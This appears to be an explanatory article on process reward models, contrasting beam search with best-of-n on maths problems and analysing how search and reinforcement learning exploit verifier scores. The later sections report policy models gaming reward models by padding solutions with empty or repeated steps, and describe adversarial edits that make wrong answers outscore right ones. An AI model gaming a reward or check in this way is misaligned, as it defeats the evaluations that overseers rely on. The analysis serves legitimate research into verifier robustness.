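# How search exploits process reward models when the inference budget grows

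## Step verifiers and the searches they guide

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem in written steps. Because it samples its words from a probability distribution, it writes a different solution on each attempt, and only some attempts succeed. Researchers can therefore get a model to solve more problems without retraining it by having it write many solutions and using a second model, a verifier, to choose among them. If the verifier can also score unfinished solutions, a search program can drop the poor beginnings and continue the good ones. This kind of search does well when the model may write only a few solutions per problem, but with a budget of hundreds it can do worse than the simpler method of choosing among finished solutions.

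The *policy model* writes the solutions. Each solution is divided into *steps* by layout more than by logic. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their policy model to put each step on a new line, and later groups also split solutions at line breaks, so one step may contain a whole derivation and the next a single sum. A *prefix* is a partial solution that runs from the first step to some later one.

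A *process reward model*, or PRM, takes the problem and a prefix of a solution and scores the prefix's latest step, normally between 0 and 1. A ten-step solution gets ten scores, each based only on the problem and the steps up to that point. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to a finished solution. It is trained on solutions labeled only by whether their final answer was right.

Outcome labels can also teach a model to estimate the value of prefixes. Lightman and colleagues trained a model by giving every token in a solution the same target, based on whether the final answer was correct. When a prefix appears in both correct and incorrect solutions, the model minimizes its average error by predicting the fraction that are correct. A verifier that learns from final answers in this way and then scores partial solutions is an *outcome value model*, or OVM. Yu, Li and Wang (2025),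 in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared searches guided by OVMs and PRMs. OVMs need no step labels, but *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes their estimates as less accurate than those from sampling many completions of each prefix.

### Two kinds of step label

PRMs need step labels, which, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), still come mostly from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations.

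Lightman and colleagues had human annotators mark steps as positive, negative or neutral and stop at the first negative one, which gave about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators used neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unpromising. When scoring solutions, Lightman and colleagues counted neutral as positive, so they measured only whether a step was correct, and a correct step in a useless direction could still score well.

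Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotator with sampling. To label a step, they had a language model complete the solution several times from the end of that step, then compared each final answer with the known one. The *Monte Carlo label* is the share of completions that reach the right answer, so 12 out of 16 gives a label of 0.75. In a "hard" variant, the label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels from eight completions. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, which compared beam search with best-of-n across budgets, used the share of correct completions out of sixteen.

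A Monte Carlo label estimates how likely a prefix is to succeed, which depends on the model that completes it. If a step contains an arithmetic slip that the completing model often corrects two lines later, half the completions may succeed, and the wrong step gets 0.5. A correct opening to a difficult proof gets about 0.06 if the same model can finish it only once in sixteen tries. *SCAN* (2025) treats such mismatches between label and correctness as noise caused by the completing model's mistakes. They are noise only if the label is meant to judge the step. Both numbers may still accurately forecast what that particular model will do with the prefix, and Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define a prefix's success probability relative to a given language model.

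Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the same 860,000 training examples in two ways, once by Monte Carlo completion and once by having a large language model judge each step. They tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. On a measure that balances performance on flawed and sound solutions, the PRM with judged labels scored 46.5 and the one with Monte Carlo labels 40.1. A PRM trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues, with less than a third as many examples, scored 56.5. The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight solutions, with 65.9% of final answers right using Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% using judged labels and 64.9% using human labels. These last gaps are too small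 to mean much, but the gaps in error-finding are large, so it is unsafe to assume that a PRM that picks good answers also recognizes good steps.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the name "process reward model" is ambiguous because it covers both kinds of verifier. Snell and colleagues' PRM is the forecasting kind.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a verifier:

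1. The policy model writes n complete solutions, each independently of the rest.
2. The PRM scores every step of every solution.
3. An aggregation rule turns the step scores of each solution into one number.
4. The program returns the solution with the highest number.

Weighted best-of-n lets solutions that agree support one another:

1. Sample n solutions and score them as before.
2. Group together the solutions that have the same final answer.
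3. Add up the scores within each group.
4. Return the answer whose group has the largest sum.

If one solution ends in 12 and scores 0.9, while three end in 15 and score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, plain best-of-n returns 12, but the weighted form returns 15 because the three scores sum to 1.2. Because the weighted form is partly a vote, a single overrated solution affects it less. The benefit varies. Snell and colleagues used the weighted form throughout, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from it. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a 70-billion-parameter policy model, it raised accuracy from 44.5% to 45.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but lowered it from 93.2% to 92.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

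The *aggregation rule* usually takes the last step's score, the minimum score, or the product of all the scores. These rules can rank the same solutions differently. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and another scores 0.7 at each of its four steps. The first ranks higher by the last step (0.8 to 0.7) and by the product (0.26 to 0.24), but lower by the minimum (0.4 to 0.7). The product also penalizes length, since each further step multiplies the total by a number below 1. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, and ten give 0.60.

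Which rule for combining step scores makes sense depends on the labels. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that every step is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score. If each score is a forecast of final success, multiplying the scores counts much of the same evidence repeatedly, while the forecast at the last step already takes in the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues make this argument, and in their tests the last step's score worked best with Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better with human or judged labels. Snell and colleagues also found that the last step's score worked best for their Monte Carlo PRM. The choice sometimes matters little. With human labels and 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, Lightman and colleagues solved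 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

### Choosing after every step

Beam search brings the verifier in earlier. It has two settings: N, the number of prefixes under consideration, and M, the number of continuations sampled from each survivor. In the version of Snell and colleagues it runs as follows:

1. The policy model writes N candidate first steps.
2. The PRM scores each prefix by its latest step.
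3. The program keeps the N/M prefixes with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The policy model writes M different next steps for each survivor, which brings the number of prefixes back to N.
5. The program repeats from the scoring in step 2 until the solutions are complete or it reaches a limit of 40 rounds.
6. Weighted best-of-n picks the answer from the N final candidates.

With N = 16 and M = 4, the policy model writes sixteen first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best four. The policy model then writes four second steps for each, producing sixteen two-step prefixes with only four different first steps among them. The next round keeps four of these prefixes, and all four may share the same first step, because the procedure doesn't reserve a place for the others. If they do, every later candidate also starts with that step, and if it contains a fatal mistake,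 the search can't return to a different one.

Best-of-16 on the same problem continues sixteen independent openings to the end. If every solution is five steps long, the policy model writes eighty steps under either method, but the verifier selects at different points. In best-of-n, it selects once, among finished solutions. In beam search, it selects after each of the first four steps, discarding three-quarters of the prefixes each time, and then once more at the end. A larger M discards a larger share of the prefixes each round. Snell and colleagues tried M = 4, which keeps 64 prefixes per round at N = 256, and M = √N, which keeps 16.

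Lookahead search tries to make each cut better informed:

1. The policy model writes N candidate steps, as in beam search.
2. From each prefix it writes up to k further steps, always taking its most probable next word, and stops early if the solution ends.
3. The PRM scores the end of this extension, and that score becomes the score of the original prefix.
4. The program keeps the top N/M of the original prefixes, samples M next steps from each, and repeats.

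With k = 0 this is ordinary beam search. With a larger k, the program takes more of a step's consequences into account before deciding on it, which should help if the PRM is accurate. Snell and colleagues regard the method as a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a family of algorithms best known from game-playing programs, without the random exploration those algorithms use while learning the value of positions.

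### Budget, coverage and accuracy

Comparing search methods fairly requires a common unit of compute. The *generation budget* is the amount of sampling allowed per problem, counted in complete solutions or their equivalent. For best-of-n it is n. For beam search with N prefixes per round, Snell and colleagues count N. For k-step lookahead search they count N × (k + 1), so with k = 3 a budget of 64 allows only sixteen prefixes per round.

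Yu and colleagues instead define the "sample size" of beam search as the number of surviving prefixes, N/M. In their main comparison M was 8, so in a search recorded as 32 samples the policy model wrote 256 candidate steps per round, against 32 for independent sampling at the same recorded size. This accounting favours search by a factor of about eight, so wherever search loses, it does so despite that advantage.

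*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one of the solutions produced is correct, and *accuracy* is the share for which the single returned answer is correct. When the returned answer comes from those same solutions, accuracy cannot exceed coverage, and the gap between them is the share of problems for which a correct solution was produced but not chosen. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem on seven benchmarks. Coverage averaged 74.7%, while a plain majority vote among the eight returned the right answer for 66.2%. Both figures rest on checking final answers, and a right answer can follow from wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues had people read solutions with correct answers and found reasoning errors in a substantial share of them, with a larger share on harder problems.

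In independent sampling, if each solution has probability p of being right, coverage is the chance that at least one of n solutions is right, or 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.05, that is 19% for four solutions, 56% for sixteen and 96% for sixty-four. This coverage doesn't depend on the verifier. In beam search, the verifier affects coverage as well as the final choice, because a prefix that the program discards never becomes a solution. Snell and colleagues plot accuracy, which can suffer from errors during the search or at the final choice, while Yu and colleagues plot coverage, which only errors during the search can reduce.

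### What counts as exploitation

*Exploitation*, or over-optimization, means selecting steps that raise the verifier's score without raising the chance of a correct solution. A similar problem occurs in training. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a policy model trained directly on PRM scores can learn to produce systematic quirks that the PRM rewards, with no gain in reasoning. In search, the policy model produces the quirks by chance, without any retraining, and the program keeps them because they score well.

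Search can exploit a PRM's errors only if they differ between candidates, so that some bad prefixes rank above good ones. Park and colleagues found that PRMs often overestimate the chance of success, especially on hard and unfamiliar problems, but they also point out that best-of-n and beam search use only the order of the scores. Adding 0.1 to every prefix's score would not change which prefixes beam search keeps.

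Detecting exploitation directly would require measuring both the verifier's score for the selected solutions and the share of them that are correct, at a series of budgets. Exploitation is present where the score rises while the share correct stays flat or falls. An accuracy curve shows only the second measurement, and a search can lose accuracy for other reasons. Beam search may be less accurate than best-of-n because random error in the scores led it to discard every prefix that could still have reached the right answer, even if the verifier doesn't systematically overrate any kind of step. It may also end with sixteen near-copies of one solution, which makes the weighted vote worthless. Lookahead search may do worse because it uses most of its budget to look ahead. If the selected solutions have lower verifier scores than those from best-of-n, the search has failed to find high-scoring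 solutions, which is a different problem from exploitation.

Exploitation is easier to diagnose in best-of-n than in beam search. Adding solutions to a pool can't lower its highest score or its coverage, so if accuracy falls, the verifier must be ranking new wrong solutions above right ones that were already there. Lightman and colleagues saw a slight fall of this kind on the easiest fifth of their problems when an outcome reward model chose the solutions, and none when their PRM did. Snell and colleagues reported that a PRM trained on Lightman's human labels was easy to exploit with best-of-n alone when their policy model, PaLM 2, wrote the solutions. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from the GPT-4 solutions in the training data. In beam search, a larger N changes which prefixes survive every round, so the top score and the coverage can each rise or fall, and a study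 has to measure them separately to tell exploitation from bad pruning.

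## How beam search loses its lead over best-of-n as the budget grows

The finding comes from an experiment that Charlie Snell, Jaehoon Lee, Kelvin Xu and Aviral Kumar published in August 2024, in a study of how best to use a fixed amount of computing on a single question. They examined two methods. In one, a program searches against a PRM, and in the other, the policy model revises its own earlier answers. The budget curves that later groups cite and try to repeat come from the search method.

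### Models and settings

The policy model was PaLM 2-S* (Codey), a Google language model. Snell and colleagues chose it because it could solve some MATH problems but far from all of them, which left room for a verifier to improve its results. They used 12,000 problems for training and 500 for testing, the same split as Lightman and colleagues. To get solutions with one step per line, they included four correct GPT-4 solutions from Lightman's data in the prompt as examples.

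Snell and colleagues made the PRM by training the same base model further. The policy model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, about 192,000 in all. Each step's Monte Carlo label took 16 completions, so a ten-step solution needed 160. They threw out solutions that had no readable final answer, because these made the PRM worse in early trials.

This PRM was closely matched to its policy model, because the same model, under the same prompt, wrote the training solutions, the completions and the test solutions. This removes the mismatch that Snell and colleagues had blamed for the weakness of a PRM trained on human labels. Beam search still creates one mismatch, because the PRM was trained on solutions sampled freely from the policy model but now ranks prefixes that it has already selected over several rounds. These prefixes may be odd in ways that free samples seldom are.

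Beam search and best-of-n both chose their final answers by the same weighted vote over the PRM's last-step scores, so comparing them tests only whether it helps to use the PRM before the solutions are complete. Using the PRM also made best-of-n a strong baseline. Snell and colleagues trained an outcome reward model from the same base model, and it chose among finished solutions less well than the PRM did, and the gap grew with the number of samples. This is a little surprising, since a PRM does the same job as an outcome model when only its last-step score is used. The researchers suggest that the step labels may have helped mainly by giving the model a better internal representation of the problem.

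Snell and colleagues ran both forms of beam search, M = 4 and M = √N, at budgets up to 256. They added a three-step lookahead to each, and a one-step lookahead to the form with M = √N. What the settings amount to at four budgets is a matter of arithmetic:

| Budget | Prefixes kept per round, M = 4 | Prefixes kept per round, M = √N | Prefixes under consideration, 1-step lookahead | Prefixes under consideration, 3-step lookahead |
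|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 64 | 16 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| 256 | 64 | 16 | 128 | 64 |

The two forms of beam search are identical at a budget of 16, where √N is 4, but differ at larger budgets. With M = 4, a larger budget enlarges the pool, but a quarter of the prefixes still survive each cut. With M = √N, a larger budget also shrinks the fraction that survives, to an eighth at 64 and a sixteenth at 256.

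### The price of looking ahead

The last two columns of the table follow from the formula for the compute used by lookahead search, N × (k + 1). In each round, the policy model generates k + 1 steps per prefix instead of one. The search uses the k further steps only to get a score and then discards them.

For k = 3 the multiplier is 4, so a budget of 256 allows 64 prefixes, and 16 of them survive each round if M = 4. A budget of 16 allows four prefixes, of which one survives. A budget of 4 allows only one prefix, so there are no alternatives to choose between and the lookahead is wasted.

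The rule overestimates the compute that lookahead search uses, because an extension stops when the solution ends. Suppose a solution has five steps and k = 3. The policy model can look three steps ahead after each of the first two steps, two after the third, one after the fourth, and none after the fifth. That makes nine extra steps and fourteen in total, whereas the rule counts twenty. For a ten-step solution, the total is 34 and the rule counts 40. If every solution had five steps, a search counted as 256 solutions under the rule would use only as much compute as about 179. Even then, lookahead search would generate nearly three times as many steps per prefix as beam search.

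In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, the conference version of the study, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) also count the compute used to run the PRM. Since the PRM is as large as the policy model, they estimate that scoring doubles the compute for every method that uses it. This affects beam search and best-of-n equally, so their order stays the same, but both now use more compute relative to a plain majority vote, which needs no PRM.

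Neither way of counting measures the amount of text directly. If search favours very short solutions, a budget of 256 produces less text than expected, and if it favours solutions that run close to the limit of 40 rounds, it produces more. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, ran beam search with one policy model and two different PRMs. In their worked example, one PRM rewarded short, wrong solutions, while the other led to longer, correct ones. Comparing methods at equal N therefore only roughly compares them at equal compute.

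### The shape of the curves

At small budgets, beam search was well ahead of best-of-n. The gap closed as the budget rose, and at the largest budgets beam search was level with best-of-n or below it. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. In lecture slides that share the paper's title, Snell and colleagues report that every method using the PRM beat the majority vote. The written accounts don't give accuracies for individual points on these curves. The accuracy axis is marked from 10% to 40%, which limits how large any gap could have been but doesn't show its size at the largest budgets.

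Most retellings make the extent of beam search's decline sound clearer than it is. In August 2024 Snell and colleagues wrote that at larger budgets beam search was "often underperforming the best-of-N baseline", but in the next paragraph they wrote that the two methods perform similarly in aggregate when the budget is high. Both statements appear, slightly reworded, in the conference version, while the slides include only the second.

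The two statements may have different scopes. The first summarizes a comparison that included both forms of beam search, and the second introduces an analysis that used only M = 4. Both would be true if M = √N, the form with the harsher cuts, dropped below best-of-n while M = 4 stayed level with it. But Snell and colleagues do not say in words which form dropped below best-of-n.

Beam search's small deficit at a budget of 256 could also be due to chance. With 500 test problems, a gap of one percentage point is five problems. Suppose that beam search and best-of-n are equally good, and that on 75 of the problems one happens to be right and the other wrong. The difference between their scores would then vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and Snell and colleagues report no repeated runs for these curves. The disappearance of beam search's large early lead is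 the safer finding because it is much harder to attribute to chance.

In Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024), Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush tried to replicate Snell and colleagues' findings using five random seeds. They applied the same beam search settings to Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, with budgets from 1 to 256. Beam search with a budget of 4 matched best-of-n with 16, and with a budget of 16 it matched best-of-n with 256, so its advantage in samples saved grew from fourfold to sixteenfold. Averaged over all problems, beam search remained better. It fell behind best-of-n only on the simpler problems, especially at large budgets.

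This counts against the claim of an overall reversal, especially since, as Liu and colleagues point out, the Hugging Face team used a PRM trained on a different policy model's solutions, which should have made its scores less reliable. The conference version of the 2024 study cites both the Hugging Face work and that of Liu and colleagues as independent reproductions of its main findings, specifically that extra sampling can help a small model more than extra parameters would. The reproductions give much less clear support for best-of-n overtaking beam search, since Liu and colleagues found that either method could win, depending on the PRM and the policy model.

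### Is exploitation the cause?

Snell and colleagues say that the diminishing returns are "likely due to exploitation of the PRM's predictions". As evidence, they point to some beam search solutions that contain repetitive steps that add nothing, or that stop after only one or two steps. They also cite results on the easiest problems, where beam search became less accurate as the budget grew but best-of-n did not.

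We would expect both observations if search were exploiting the PRM, but they don't show that it was. Neither version of the study plots PRM scores beside correctness at each budget, which would test this directly. Both versions include six example solutions with a PRM score at each step, but Snell and colleagues picked these by hand and do not say how common such solutions were, or whether they were more common at a budget of 256 than at 4. If repetitive solutions were just as common at 4, when search was beating best-of-n, repetition cannot explain why it lost its lead.

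To sort the test problems by difficulty, Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 solutions for each one. They sorted the problems once by the share of correct solutions and once by the average PRM score, and the methods compared in much the same way under both sortings. So when the policy model samples freely, the PRM's average score seems to put the problems in roughly the right order. Exploitation would show up in how the PRM ranks competing prefixes for the same problem after search has selected among them, which the free samples don't test.

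The conference version also reports results for best-of-n without the weighted vote, which picks the single highest-scoring solution. With the outcome reward model, Snell and colleagues saw "Goodharting" at high budgets, a term from Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They report no such effect with the PRM, and plain best-of-n remained close to the weighted form. The PRM thus appears to work well for selecting from a large pool of complete, independent solutions. Beam search's problem probably arises during the step-by-step selection or from its effect on the final pool.

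That narrows the possible causes but doesn't single out exploitation. The Hugging Face team examined their search trees and saw that a single high-scoring step could dominate the tree. On an easy problem, this can do harm even if the step deserves its score. Suppose the policy model solves a problem 70% of the time. The right answer will almost always win a vote among 256 independent solutions. Suppose also that beam search settles on one opening, and that such openings are sound 90% of the time, well above average. If the opening is sound, the search will very likely succeed, but in the other 10% of cases all 256 final solutions start with the same mistake and the vote can't correct it. Beam search then loses to best-of-n by about ten points because its final solutions all share an opening, even though the PRM chose better openings than chance would.

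So a fall in accuracy on easy problems, the stronger of the two pieces of evidence, has at least one explanation that requires only that the PRM sometimes makes mistakes. Random error in the scores could also explain it, and Snell and colleagues could have measured its effect. For a different question in the conference version, they built a deliberately noisy PRM, which replaced its score p with 1 − p in a random 20% of cases, but they used it only to choose among finished solutions. Running beam search with the same noisy PRM could have shown how quickly random errors erase beam search's lead, and so how much of the loss might still be due to exploitation.

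The paper's wording became more tentative. In August 2024 it described the fall on easy problems as "suggesting signs of exploitation", and in 2025 as "suggesting possible exploitation". Both versions say more generally that exploitation is the likely cause of the diminishing returns. "Likely" seems a little strong for this kind of evidence, though exploitation may well be part of the cause.

### Why lookahead search did worst

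The biggest change between the two versions concerns lookahead search. Snell and colleagues originally attributed its poor results to how much of the budget the lookahead uses and to exploitation of the reward model. They thought exploitation explained why the most powerful search method underperformed the most. The conference version and the lecture slides mention only the budget use.

The retreat was sensible, because a comparison at equal budget mixes the two reasons. With k = 3, lookahead search at a budget of 256 considers 64 prefixes, while beam search considers 256. If lookahead search does worse, it may have chosen badly or chosen well from a much smaller pool. One could separate these explanations by comparing the methods at equal N, with lookahead search at a budget of 256 and beam search at a budget of 64. Both then consider 64 prefixes and, with M = 4, keep 16. If lookahead search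 did better, it would be choosing better steps but using too much compute to do so. If it did worse, looking ahead would itself be harmful, and exploitation would be a serious possible cause. The existing runs already contain the data for this comparison, but Snell and colleagues do not discuss it in either version.

It is also doubtful that lookahead search was the most powerful method at equal budget, if power means finding solutions with high PRM scores. Lookahead bases each choice on a score closer to the final one that decides the vote, but a pool one quarter the size gives the program fewer chances of a high score. Snell and colleagues don't report the PRM scores of finished solutions by method, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

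A third possible reason is that a longer lookahead may not give better estimates of a step's value. Snell and colleagues expected that it would if the PRM was accurate, but their PRM already predicts the chance of success from each step. If those predictions were perfect, lookahead would add nothing. Their lookahead also follows a single continuation instead of sampling several.

Even with a perfect PRM, lookahead search can prefer the worse of two prefixes. Suppose one prefix succeeds in 60% of sampled completions and another in 40%. Beam search ranks them correctly. But suppose the most probable continuation of the first contains a mistake and reaches a point from which only 10% of completions succeed, while that of the second reaches a point from which 90% succeed. Lookahead search then prefers the second prefix. It discards the continuation and samples new steps from the prefix, so the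 chance of success returns to 40%. Always taking the most probable word removes the randomness from the lookahead, but the score still depends on a single path that may be atypical.

A lookahead can therefore improve the ranking only where the PRM scores later steps so much more accurately than early ones that this makes up for relying on one path. This may often be true, since the end of a calculation is easier to judge than its first line, but the study doesn't establish whether it was true for this PRM.

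In the conference version, Snell and colleagues suggest that lookahead search might do better with still larger budgets, or with a PRM trained on the prefixes that a tree search visits. Neither of the two reproductions they cite tested lookahead search, so they don't settle the question. Hugging Face tested best-of-n, beam search and a more varied form of beam search, and Liu and colleagues left out all lookahead methods because Snell and colleagues had already found lookahead inefficient.

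## Repetition, short solutions and skipped reasoning

Beam search sometimes produced repetitive or very short solutions, which are part of the evidence that search exploits the reward model. Snell and colleagues printed six examples with step scores, which show which features of a solution raised the score and which simply did not lower it.

### Padded endings on correct answers

One problem uses three made-up units. If 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The policy model first calculates that 1 dap is 1.75 yaps (scoring 0.21) and that 1 yap is 0.6 baps (0.32). The third step is only a statement that these values can now go into the problem (0.31). The policy model then converts 42 baps to 70 yaps (0.60) and 70 yaps to 40 daps (0.87), and states the answer, 40 (0.92).

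That is correct, and the solution could have ended there, after six steps. But the policy model writes nine more. It writes "And we're done!" (0.91) and "And that is our final answer" (0.90), restates the result, and then repeats both sentences with the same scores. The last three entries appear to contain no words, and each scores 0.64.

Another problem asks for x in 441 + 2(21)(19) + 361 = x. The policy model uses the fact that 441 is 21² and 361 is 19² to rewrite the sum as (21 + 19)², which equals 1,600. The step that states the general rule for squaring a sum scores 0.33, and the score peaks at 0.95 in the sixth step. The next four steps repeat or announce the answer and score 0.93 or 0.94, and the formatted last line scores 0.91.

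In a third problem, the policy model has to find the point on the line y = −x + 6 that is equally far from (10, −10) and the origin. It correctly finds (8, −2), whose squared distance to each point is 68. The PRM's scores stay close to zero for most of the derivation. They reach 0.12 when the policy model finds that x is 8, and 0.36 when it states the answer. A closing "That's correct" raises the score to 0.39. This gain is small, but it is the clearest case in these examples of an empty remark raising a score.

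All three answers are correct, so these solutions are examples of wasted steps. They don't show the search selecting a wrong answer over a right one, which it would have to do to lose accuracy.

Snell and colleagues point to the daps problem as an example of repetition, but they don't identify any of the six printed examples as a solution with only one or two steps, and at least five are longer than that. The short, wrong solutions in Liu and colleagues' worked example are better evidence that search can produce such solutions, though they came from a different PRM and policy model.

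Filler also appears without search. Snell and colleagues also print solutions from their revision model, a version of the same base model that they trained to correct its earlier attempts. No PRM chose the steps in these solutions, yet they contain lines such as "Right." and "Correct." Beam search may have prolonged a pattern that was already common in the model's output. Measuring how much it added would require counting such lines in samples drawn without search and in search results for the same problems.

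### What padding earns under each rule

The daps scores can be used to check directly whether the padding raised the solution's overall score. The table shows that score under five aggregation rules at three points: when the solution states the answer, after the six closing lines that follow, and at its actual end. The sum and the mean are not among the usual rules for choosing a solution, but both matter in the tests described later.

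| Rule | Answer stated (6 steps) | Six lines later (12 steps) | Actual end (15 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Minimum | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Product | 0.010 | 0.0055 | 0.0014 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Sum | 3.23 | 8.66 | 10.58 |

Padding raises only the mean and the sum of the step scores. It never raises the minimum, because the lowest-scoring step remains, and it always lowers the product. Under last-step scoring, which Snell and colleagues used, this solution would have scored highest if it had ended at step six, so its padding doesn't count as exploitation.

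The search could keep such steps anyway, because they barely lower the score. Once the policy model has written a right answer, nearly every completion will end with the same answer, so a Monte Carlo label stays near 1 whatever remark comes next. A PRM trained on human labels would probably not score the remark lower either, since it contains no mistake. Beam search also never compares a prefix with a shorter version of itself. In the seventh round, a prefix ending in "And we're done!" at 0.91 is compared with other seven-step prefixes, and if those are still converting units at 0.60, it ranks well above them. If none of the four continuations that the policy model samples from this prefix ends the solution, they are all more filler.

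Snell and colleagues removed training solutions that had no readable final answer, which may have made this worse. The filter would have removed any solution that rambled until it reached the length limit, leaving the PRM few examples in which endless closing remarks led to failure. This is a guess, since they don't report what the removed solutions looked like.

Padding could still reduce accuracy in two ways. First, in the weighted vote, a correct solution whose score falls from 0.92 to 0.64 loses almost a third of its weight, and a wrong solution at 0.70 would outweigh it. Second, if a padded prefix with a wrong answer keeps a score of 0.5 in every round, it will outrank any slower prefix whose scores resemble those of the correct daps solution, which scored 0.32 or less for its first three steps. Both are possible under last-step scoring, but the printed examples show neither, because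 they include no competing wrong solution and no padded solution with a wrong answer.

### Why a short solution can score well

The product rule penalizes length. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a solution score of 0.60, while two such steps give 0.90. A shorter solution can score higher even if its individual steps score lower. For example, two steps at 0.88 give 0.77, while ten steps at 0.97 give 0.74. Since a step is often a line of text, the policy model can also raise a solution's score by writing two calculations on one line, without changing the mathematics.

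The minimum rule favours short solutions less directly. Extra steps don't lower the minimum if every step gets the same score, but real scores vary, so each extra step is another chance for a low one. Suppose the PRM has an independent 5% chance of wrongly scoring each sound step below 0.5. A sound two-step solution then has about a 90% chance of a minimum score of at least 0.5, while a sound ten-step solution has about a 60% chance.

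Neither argument explains the short solutions that Snell and colleagues saw, because their search and their vote both used only the latest step's score. Two solutions whose last steps score 0.9 therefore count equally, however many steps each took.

Last-step scoring can favour short solutions because the score rises as a solution progresses. The daps solution contained no mistakes, but its score rose from 0.21 to 0.92 because the policy model still had many chances to go wrong after a correct opening and almost none once it had stated an answer. Beam search compares prefixes after the same number of steps, so it favours those that have progressed furthest. Suppose that in the first round one prefix makes the correct conversion and scores 0.21, while another states a wrong answer. If the PRM gives the second prefix 0.4, the search ranks it above the correct one.

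A perfect forecaster would give that wrong answer a score near zero, so the mechanism also requires a PRM that overrates unsupported answers. That seems plausible, since a bare answer gives the PRM little to check, but Snell and colleagues didn't test it. The mechanism also fits their results rather poorly, because beam search lost accuracy on easy problems, where sound openings already score high and a wrong answer would need a very high score to displace them.

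Another possible reason is the training data. A policy model that samples freely may stop after two steps mainly on very easy problems, which it usually gets right. A PRM trained on those samples could then learn to give early endings high scores. When a search selects early endings on other problems because they score well, an early ending no longer indicates a correct solution. One could test this by comparing how often short solutions with the same PRM score are correct in free samples and in search results.

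### Rewards that pay for extra steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found much more extreme repetition when they trained a policy model on PRM scores. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it writes high-reward text more often. Their policy model was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and they built the PRM from the same model with automatic step labels. The reward combined points for a correct final answer with the sum of the PRM's scores over all the steps.

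The resulting policy model was less accurate on MATH than one trained on final answers alone, and its solutions kept getting longer. The solution to one problem, which asks for the tenth term of a number sequence, opens with "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96). None of these steps contains any mathematics. Much later, the solution has one-word steps such as "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13), and a step that is just an emoji (0.20). The total reward was 146.42, which requires well over a hundred steps because no step can score above 1.

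Because the step scores are summed, even the step that scored 0.12 raised the total. The policy model is rewarded for adding any step that scores above zero, however poor the step is. In beam search with last-step scoring, a drop to 0.12 would almost certainly eliminate the prefix. The October 2024 study therefore confirms that a PRM can give high scores to steps with no content, but the runaway length came from summing the scores.

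Gao and colleagues also tested the rewards on solutions they had padded themselves. They took a correct reference solution and added nonsense steps at the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence. With the plain sum, the first two kinds of padding earned far more than the original solution. A length penalty didn't prevent this. When the last sentence was repeated often enough, the padded solution also scored higher than the original under the length penalty and under a reward normalized for length. This case is the closest to the daps solution, whose mean score also rose as it repeated its closing lines.

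Their own remedies remove the gain from extra steps rather than just reducing it. One caps every reward at zero, so only poor steps affect the total, by lowering it. The other uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward, so the intermediate scores cancel out when the rewards are added up. A run of filler steps that all score 0.9 then adds nothing to the total. Both remedies stabilized training in their experiments.

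### Padding wrong answers on purpose

Averaging fails to stop padding for a simple reason, which Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, put into a formula. If a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and someone appends m steps with a mean score of u, the overall mean changes by

m / (k + m) × (u − r).

The mean score rises whenever the new steps average higher than the earlier ones. The six closing lines of the daps solution averaged 0.905 and the six steps before them averaged 0.538, so the closing lines raised the mean by 0.18.

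Shihab and Afrin then looked for cases in which this makes a wrong solution score higher than a right one. A program edited correct solutions to GSM8K problems so that the final answer became wrong, and it counted an exploit only if the PRM's score for the whole solution went up. The five kinds of edit were appending a confident conclusion, inserting plausible checking steps, wrapping the wrong conclusion in authoritative mathematical language, overwriting the final number, and repeating the wrong answer several times. Each kind had five strengths, which made 25 categories. The search algorithm tried 45 edits per solution and kept the most damaging one in each category, so that one successful trick wouldn't crowd out the rest.

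Their main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open PRM from Zhang and colleagues. In a run with 107 correct starting solutions, they found 44 exploits when they averaged the step scores and only one when they took the minimum. The largest rise in the mean was 0.294, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found an exploit for about 17% of the starting solutions, or under 4% counting only rises above 0.1.

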